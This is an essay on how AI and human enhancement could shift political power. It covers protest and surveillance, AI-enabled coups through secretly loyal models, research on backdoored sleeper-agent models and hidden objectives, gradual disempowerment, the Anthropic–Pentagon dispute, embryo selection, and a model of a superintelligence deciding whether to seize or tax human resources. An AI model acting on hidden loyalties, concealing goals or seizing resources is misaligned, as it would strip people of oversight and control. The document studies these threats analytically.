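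| Form of leverage | Why rulers have had to respect it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Work stops without the strikers | The cost of replacing them |
| Taxes | Most revenue comes from people's wages and spending | The share that comes from people |
| Military service | Large wars need many recruits | The number of soldiers a war requires |
| Revolt | It can cost the elite everything | Its chance of success, and what the majority has to lose |
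| Disobedience | Orders pass through many hands | The number of people who could refuse |

### Protest and surveillance

Mass protests already succeed less often than they once did. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, covers 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 per cent in the 1990s but has been below 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns have done even worse since 2010, succeeding 8 per cent of the time.

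Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found earlier that campaigns were much more likely to win when soldiers or police changed sides, and that this happened more often when the crowds were large. A conscript may hesitate to shoot if his sister could be among the protesters. Campaigns since 2010 have been smaller, with an average peak of 1.3 per cent of the population, down from 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. They have also relied more on marches, which put less pressure on a government than strikes do. Governments have learned to divide movements and monitor them online. Today's AI models cannot have caused most of the decline, which came before them, but replacing soldiers with machines would remove the restraint that comes from having relatives in the crowd.

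China provides the best evidence on surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three other economists, examined local governments' purchases of facial recognition during the 2010s. Officials bought more of it after unrest in their area. The economists used the weather to test whether it worked, since more people protest on fine days. Fine weather increased protests less where officials had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts also developed more new products, including commercial ones, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

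Surveillance has not ended Chinese protests. In November 2022 crowds in several cities demonstrated against the government's COVID restrictions. Police used phone data and cameras to trace many of the protesters, but the government lifted most of the restrictions within two weeks, partly because they were failing and damaging the economy. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted about 1,400 acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, almost 50% more than a year earlier. Better counting may explain some of the rise. Most of the protests were about wages, housing or land, and few challenged the government's right to rule. Surveillance may therefore be better at stopping people from organising against a regime than from complaining.

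### Coups with fewer accomplices

A coup usually needs many accomplices, and any of them may refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build an AI system could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and it might pass that loyalty on to later systems it helps build. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion or hacking to seize power.

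If an unlawful order must pass through 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying whatever the others do, the chance that all of them obey is about 12 per cent. If copies of one AI model filled all 20 posts, they would probably all obey or all refuse. An AI that reliably refused unlawful orders could therefore prevent more coups than human officers do, but if the AI always obeyed its leader, there would be no officers left who might refuse.

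Experiments suggest that AI models can have hidden loyalties, which inspectors can sometimes detect. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. Outside inspectors may therefore need much more access than customers get. Neither experiment used a model that was loyal to a person or able to carry out a coup.

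Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several institutions. Governments would also need rules requiring military AI to obey the law rather than an individual. The danger of a coup depends on how much of the state's work AI does. In 2026, people still operated nearly all weapons and held the offices that a coup would have to capture, so a would-be dictator needed accomplices.

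### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human work and thought, so they fail if they neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

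In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and they would have less to spend. Companies would have reason to produce less for them and more for whoever had the money.

Competition would drive this change, because a company that insisted on human supervision would fall behind one that let AI make its decisions. Employers and students would invest less in skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make people with those skills easier to replace. Voters might try to protect themselves through the state, but companies that had grown rich from automation could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion.

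Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford necessities. Obedient AI would not prevent either outcome, because every company's AI could do what its owner wanted while competition drove the economy away from what people need. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

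The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. They must also assume that people who can still vote will fail to use their votes in time. Companies' influence over politicians makes this possible, but democracies have taxed and regulated very rich industries before. The case for gradual disempowerment is strongest where voters already have little influence.

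### The intelligence curse and the oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect companies to automate junior jobs first and then more senior ones. Like Hadshar, they think governments that earn their money from AI instead of people will have less reason to look after their citizens. They compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of states that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. They want developers to build tools that help people work rather than replace them, and governments to spread control of AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions.

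Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil-producing states were 50 per cent more likely than others to have authoritarian governments. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway discovered its oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service, and used much of the income to build a public investment fund.

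Rulers with oil income still face the threat of revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. His subjects got money but no vote on how he governed, so in republican terms they were as dominated as before.

In one respect, AI might be more dangerous than the comparison with oil suggests. An oil state still needs people to teach, nurse, police and fight, whereas advanced AI might do much of this work as well as pay for it. But a cheap AI model can also help citizens organise a union or start a business, which oil cannot. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, while AI companies sell to businesses whose customers are often wage earners. Mass unemployment would therefore hurt AI companies' sales until they found richer buyers. The history of oil supports Drago and Laine's view that the source of a government's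 income matters, but it also suggests that institutions built before the oil income arrives can matter more.

### What might protect people who are no longer needed

Ownership could replace wages as a source of income and influence. If citizens held shares in AI companies, directly or through a public fund, they would gain from automation. But they would depend on the government to respect their ownership. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the money. Privately held shares are harder to take away, though a small shareholder has little say in what the company does.

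Votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Retired people rarely work or fight, but democratic governments hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. This is probably the best reply to Drago and Laine, but it is incomplete because pensioners live in countries where other people still work, serve in the army and expect to grow old. Elections also work only if officials count the votes honestly and a defeated leader's subordinates stop obeying him.

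Courts have the same weakness, since judges have no troops to enforce their rulings. But they can still make an unlawful order harder to carry out by giving officials a respectable reason to disobey it.

Slow automation would give people more time to secure such protections. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but it did not find that AI was displacing workers generally. The pattern fits Drago and Laine's prediction that junior jobs go first, but workers as a whole could still have stopped most of the economy by striking.

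Competition among developers makes it harder for one leader to keep the best AI to himself. It also makes each developer easier to replace, which mattered when one of them refused its own government.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations in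 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that it was too important to lose.

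Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

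The refusal gave Anthropic little leverage because the government could replace the company. The government could also make refusing much more expensive than losing a contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of the agreement it was defending.

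Hegseth argued, partly on democratic grounds, that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces act, not unelected technology executives. An official later claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception. But the day before Hegseth announced the designation, Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits by technical means, because once it had delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it could not see how the military used the model, change it or shut it down. The two limits existed only in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

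Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in two courts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
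| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the measures | The designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written that memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin's order also blocked the government's most powerful threat, a ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

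The appeals court in Washington considered only the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges found Lin's reasoning did not apply, without rejecting it, because this law defines a risk more broadly. They concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. In their view, a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers at a government agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. On Lin's reading of the same record, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic had fixed the problem, and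 Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The dissenting appeals judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

The ruling is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will refuse to take part in a coup. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon may exclude a model because its training could make it refuse during an operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A military needs systems that keep working in battle, and a model that wrongly refused a lawful order could get people killed. But if governments buy only models that never refuse, they remove the safeguard that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider most important. A law could specify which orders a military AI must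 reject, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary would decide alone.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

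Anthropic survived its refusal and sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the military did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic had kept its two limits but had not stopped the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. That would have required every leading developer to insist on the same limits. If each of five developers had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, all five would refuse about one time in three.

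### The people who build the models

Employees of AI developers can make it harder for one company to take over work that another refuses. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, OpenAI had taken the work that Anthropic refused. The court still left the designation in place while it considered the case, and the brief did not commit anyone to withhold their work.

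Threats to leave have achieved more. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. He returned within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The employees used this leverage to restore their chief executive rather than to limit what the company could do.

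Google's employees won a temporary limit on the military use of the company's AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies continued the project, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

AI researchers may lose this leverage sooner than most workers, because developers are trying hardest to automate AI research. In August 2026, Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, under human supervision. Staff who want lasting limits on what their employers sell have reason to write those limits into binding contracts while the companies still need their work. American dockworkers have used a contract in a similar way. They won a large pay rise after a three-day strike in October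 2024, and their new contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals.

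## Human enhancement as a source of lasting advantage

People who lose leverage to machines might try to regain it by improving their own minds. They could select embryos with favourable genes, edit genes, take drugs or get brain implants. If only one class or country could do this, it might gain power over everyone else and pass that power on to its children. Hobbes's premise that nobody is strong or clever enough to be safe from the rest would then no longer hold.

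### A hereditary upper class

The molecular biologist Lee Silver described an extreme version of this in *Remaking Eden* (1997). In his imagined United States of 2350, a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry artificial genes. They run the economy, the media and research, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. The two classes rarely intermarry, and eventually they can no longer have children together.

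In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried that enhancement could undermine equal political rights, which he argued rest on a nature that all people share. Thomas Jefferson had written that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama asked what would happen to rights if biotechnology could produce both kinds of people. He wanted governments to restrict enhancement. If it proved too attractive to stop, he thought governments might have to use it to raise up the people at the bottom.

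Both fears depend on a large advantage staying within one group, and heredity alone would not keep it there. Someone with a genetic gain of 7 IQ points who has children with an unenhanced partner passes on an average of 3.5 points, and the grandchildren get less than 2 if those children also have unenhanced partners. To keep the advantage, members of an enhanced class would have to marry each other or pay for enhancement again in every generation.

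### What embryo selection can add

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score for implantation.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that the genetic potential of a couple's embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. This figure follows if genes explain half of the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation occurs among siblings. The best of ten embryos would then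 be 11.5 points above the average one.

That calculation gives the most that selection could achieve if doctors could read each embryo's potential without error. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used real scores, which explained only about 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in IQ. It simulated embryos from the DNA of 919 young Greek men, paired at random, and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, and about 2.5 from choosing among five, a typical number for one round of IVF.

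| Average gain in IQ points from choosing the best of | 2 embryos | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of each embryo's genes (Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| Scores available in 2019 (Karavani and colleagues) | – | 2.5 | 3 | – | about 5 |
| Nucleus, a company that sells the service (2026) | – | about 5 | about 7 | – | – |

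Better scores increase the gain more than extra embryos do. In Karavani and colleagues' model, the gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variation that the score explains, so a score that explains four times as much doubles the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 multiplies the gain by only about 1.7.

The gain for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a future genetic score that explains 15 per cent of the variation in IQ. If parents used it to choose among ten embryos, the child would have an expected IQ of 106 but still about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also studied 28 large families with grown-up children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, as Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains.

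Many of the best embryos never become children, because they do not survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included these losses in a model of two groups of real IVF patients. With the genetic scores available in 2016, the average gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 IQ points.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Several American companies now sell this kind of screening. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that one of them, Herasight, screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ. A full cycle typically costs $50,000 to $200,000, City News Service's *Super babies?* reports, and most customers are technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs. By 2025 there were perhaps a few hundred screened children worldwide, the oldest just over five.

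Nucleus made the boldest claim in September 2026, when it advertised 14 IQ points, the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo gain half that. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings and says it explains about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between them, after correcting for the unreliability of the ability test.

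If the 19 per cent is right, the gain of 7 points follows. But *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling for such scores at 14 per cent, based on a large study of siblings. That would mean a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos, and one person's results on two tests can differ by more than 6 points. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Nucleus's correction raises its figure.

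The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised doctors not to use polygenic screening yet.

Even a real gain of 7 points would not create a ruling class. If 1 per cent of children got it, they would make up only about 4 per cent of people with an IQ above 145. Ordinary advantages can also produce a gain this large. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points.

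### Methods that might do more

Iterated embryo selection could have far larger effects. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives upper limits of 65 IQ points for five rounds and 130 for ten, although IQ scores have no clear meaning so far above the normal range. The main technical obstacle, according to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The children might also be only distantly related to the people who raised them, which would put many parents off.

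In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He later went to prison. Intelligence would be much harder to edit. According to *Heritable polygenic editing*, a single variant usually shifts a trait like intelligence by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. A gain of 15 points would therefore take at least 100 edits, all in the right place and without causing damage. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause higher intelligence, whereas a polygenic score needs only variants that predict it.

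Drugs improve mental performance immediately, but only slightly. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of trials on healthy adults. A dose of modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved it by 0.21. These effects wear off, and rivals can use the same drugs.

Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities rather than added new ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford enabled a woman with a paralysing illness to communicate at 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, he thought implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because of the health risks. A healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a phone.

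An implant could also make its owner dependent on the company that maintains it. More than 350 blind people had received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight when it nearly went bankrupt in 2020 and stopped supporting the devices. If people came to need implants for their work, the companies that maintained the implants might gain more power than the people who had them.

### Time to copy or forbid

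A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047, so even a country that gave all its newborns 7 extra IQ points from 2027 would see little effect for decades. In 2057, only about 22 per cent of its people aged 20 to 64 would have the advantage, and the average for that age group would have risen by 1.6 points. In AI, by contrast, followers have recently trailed the leader by months.

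How far a rival falls behind depends on when it decides to copy the leader. If it starts five years after the leader, its first enhanced children will be 15 when the leader's are 20. But if it waits until the leader's children have grown up and shown that the method works, it will be a generation behind. To avoid this, it has to act on earlier evidence, such as whether the scores predict differences between siblings who are already adults.

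Price is unlikely to keep embryo selection exclusive for long. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that in 2016 screening cost about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo for couples already having IVF. IVF is expensive, but a government could pay for it, as Israel does for most women until they have two children. Patents usually expire after 20 years, about when the first children would be old enough to use their advantage.

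Laws could slow the spread of enhancement or create a monopoly. About 70 countries prohibited heritable gene editing in 2020, according to a survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues. If editing became safe and effective, a country that allowed it could pull ahead of those that kept their bans. National bans are also hard to enforce. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that patients were asking for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company.

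Secrecy would matter most for iterated selection. Ten rounds could take place in a laboratory over five years without attracting attention, but hiding thousands of exceptionally able children for the following 20 years would be much harder.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan expects useful enhancements to spread. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares them to literacy and vaccination, which are worth more to each person when others have them too. Governments paid to spread both because they wanted productive and healthy populations. He admits that some enhancements might spread too slowly. With Tony Cole and Robert Keohane, he proposed a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would offer prizes for making inventions widely available. As a last resort, it could license an invention to other producers without the owner's consent, but with compensation.

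His comparison works best for abilities that help everyone, such as resistance to infection, and less well for competitive advantages. A parent who wants a child to win a place at a leading university gains nothing if every applicant has had the same enhancement, and a state that wants better codebreakers than its rivals has no reason to share its method. Buchanan's institute would depend on the support of the countries that own the technology, which might be trying to keep it to themselves.

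### Could an enhanced majority take away rights?

Wide diffusion could create a different danger for anyone left out. The philosopher Daniel Wikler set out the problem in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Most societies let guardians make decisions for people with severe intellectual disabilities, who may be unable to manage money or consent to medical treatment. Everyone above a threshold of competence has the same freedoms, even if other people are much cleverer. But the threshold depends on how difficult ordinary life is, and people can change that. An enhanced majority might design contracts, tax rules and medical choices to suit its own abilities, then argue by the same reasoning that unenhanced people needed guardians.

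Suppose a society treated everyone more than two standard deviations below its average IQ as incompetent. With an average of 100, the threshold would be 70, and about 2 per cent of people would fall below it. If an enhanced majority averaged 130 and set the threshold two standard deviations below its own average, the threshold would be 100, and half of the unenhanced would lose their rights. If the majority averaged only 107, about 6 per cent of the unenhanced would lose theirs. Courts look at what a person can do instead of applying an IQ limit, but that standard also gets harder to meet as life gets more complicated.

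Buchanan replies that equal moral status does not depend on equal ability. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he argues that anyone who can understand moral reasons and act on them is a person, and that doing this better does not make anyone more of a person. An enhanced majority would therefore owe the unenhanced the same respect it owed its own members.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks greater intelligence brings higher moral rank, but Wikler's majority could regard the unenhanced as equals and still appoint guardians for them, supposedly for their own good. A better protection would be to keep ordinary life manageable. Buchanan, Wikler and two colleagues had argued in *From Chance to Choice* (2000) that a society partly decides who is disabled when it chooses how people will work together. Severe dyslexia, for example, is a much greater handicap where most jobs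 involve reading. An enhanced majority could keep simple versions of its contracts and forms, although it would have to accept some inconvenience for the sake of people who might be too few to outvote it.

### When an enhanced group could ignore the rest

Enhancement would break rough equality only if the unenhanced could no longer seriously hurt or help the enhanced. Present methods are far from achieving this. A few extra IQ points may help someone get a better job, but they do not protect them from a strike, a tax or a riot.

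A gain of 30 IQ points would change who held the best jobs. If 1 per cent of children had it, they would make up more than half of all people with an IQ above 145. Silver's description of who runs the economy and the media might be fairly accurate. But the enhanced would still need the other 99 per cent to grow food, maintain power stations and serve in the army. They would also compete with each other for money and office, and some would seek the support of the unenhanced, as rich politicians seek poor people's votes today.

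The danger would be greater if a whole country gained a large advantage that others could not copy. The country could supply its own workers, soldiers and scientists, so it would depend less on outsiders than a small class would. Iterated selection is the only method discussed here that might produce such a gap, and it does not yet work in humans.

A small enhanced class could become independent of everyone else if it also owned machines that did the work and the fighting. Most of its power would then come from controlling the machines, and an unenhanced group with the same machines would be almost as safe from everyone else.

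## Would a dominant power spare the weak, and could it bind itself?

A state or group whose machines did its work and its fighting would no longer need to bargain with anyone weaker. It might still treat others well because it profited from them, or because it had made a promise it could not break. Economists have long studied rulers who restrain themselves because it profits them, mostly dictators.

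### The bandit who stays

In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, yet most of them preferred him to the bandits he fought. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who rules one territory, wants to rob the same people again next year, so he leaves them enough to keep working and protects them from other thieves. Olson called this ruler's stake in his subjects' output an "encompassing interest" and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

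Suppose people would produce 100 a year if nobody taxed them, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax they expect. A tax of 50 per cent brings in the most, 25, which is half of the 50 they then produce. A tax of 80 per cent brings in only 16, because output falls to 20. A selfish ruler therefore stops at 50 per cent. He could get 50 at once by seizing a whole year's output, but if people then stopped producing, he would lose 25 in every later year. Restraint therefore brings him more only if he expects to rule for more than two years. Olson thought short reigns and uncertain successions were why dictatorships rarely have good economies for more than a generation.

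Even a secure dictator provides fewer public services than his subjects would like. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he stops spending on roads and police once another dollar of spending adds only three dollars to that income. So he won't build a road that adds two dollars to national income for every dollar he spends. A democratic majority has more reason to build it and to keep taxes down, because its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling the taxes.

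Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument assumes dictators maximise profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of the people who supplied his revenue. Olson himself wrote that dictators' appetite for military power and more territory costs society more than their palaces do.

He also noted that hunter-gatherers have little reason to conquer their neighbours or keep slaves, because captives produce too little beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. An encompassing interest therefore depends on a surplus, and a ruler has no reason to look after subjects who produce nothing he wants.

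### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that is far stronger than people and doesn't care about them. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish it, but equally strong AIs control other territories, people can move some of their production to a rival. The AI then takes less so that they stay.

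If people have nowhere to go, the AI behaves like a stationary bandit. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it would get each year after that, and *T* what it could collect every year in tax instead. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit of next year's income. It taxes rather than seizes if δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. In the example above, *S* is 50, *s* is 0 and *T* is 25, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, which means a high δ, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

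An AI that had only one chance to take anything might still pay for goods. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal, and make more only if the AI paid in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on late precolonial west central Africa, where producers dealt this way with much stronger traders. He concludes that the worst outcome requires both that people cannot punish or escape the AI and that the AI is impatient.

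The conclusion depends on seizure making the AI poorer later. If the AI could mine the zinc itself and earn 40 a year after taking over, it would get that income plus 50 at once, compared with 25 a year from taxation. It would then do better by seizing, however patient it was. Escape is also harder than in the model, because people can't take their land and minerals with them. An AI might be impatient, too, if it expected its developers to replace it within months.

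Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. It might still do people great harm as a side effect of its work, and he suggests they could pay it to stop. But people who own nothing it wants could not pay. He adds that an AI that enslaved people would feed and educate them if this raised their output, though republicans would still regard this as domination.

### Gains from trade, and who can live on them

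Thompson expects even a much stronger AI to value human work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI with a robot body can draw 20 designs or cook 40 meals in an hour, while a person can draw one design or cook 10 meals. If the AI moves one hour from cooking to drawing, and people move four hours from drawing to cooking, together they make the same number of meals and 16 more designs. Both sides gain if a meal trades for between a tenth of a design and half a design.

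Trade may not pay people enough to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for 10 meals than the same meals would cost from an AI, which needs a quarter of an hour to make them. If an hour of the AI's time costs $20, a person who makes 10 meals an hour can earn at most $5 an hour. If it costs $1, the person can earn at most 25 cents. Trade at that price would still benefit both sides, but the person might starve.

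Optimists reply that AI time will stay expensive. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human-level AI would face constraints similar to those on skilled workers, who are better than unskilled ones at every task but can't be in two places at once. If replacing a worker took a lot of scarce computing power, people might even earn more than they do now. But AI can be copied, unlike skilled workers, and manufacturers could keep building machines to run it until an hour of AI work cost little more than the electricity and hardware it used.

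Average wages have so far risen alongside automation. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that AI able to replace people in every kind of work could break this pattern. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees everyone a job or pay above any threshold, and compares workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Some still had work, but far fewer were worth the cost of feeding.

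The argument from comparative advantage also depends on each side keeping what it owns. Suppose a strong state pays a weak one 6 a year for minerals that are worth 10 to it. Over ten years it gains 40. If it seized the mine and its machines could run it at no further cost, it would gain 100, minus the cost of conquering and guarding the mine. Seizure is therefore better for the strong state whenever that cost is less than the 60 it would have paid for the minerals. AI could reduce the cost by replacing occupying troops. The weak state can raise it if it is able to wreck the mine or hurt the invader, so self-interest restrains the strong mainly where the weak still have leverage. The prospect of trade did not protect weak groups that had little leverage, as in Tasmania.

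### What would make a promise believable

A dominant power could promise to spare the weak even when it has no profit motive to do so, but it could break that promise once nobody could punish it, which makes this a severe case of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other states' survival, which they call "trampling" them. They want to protect the United States, since a rival that feels safe has less reason to start a preventive war.

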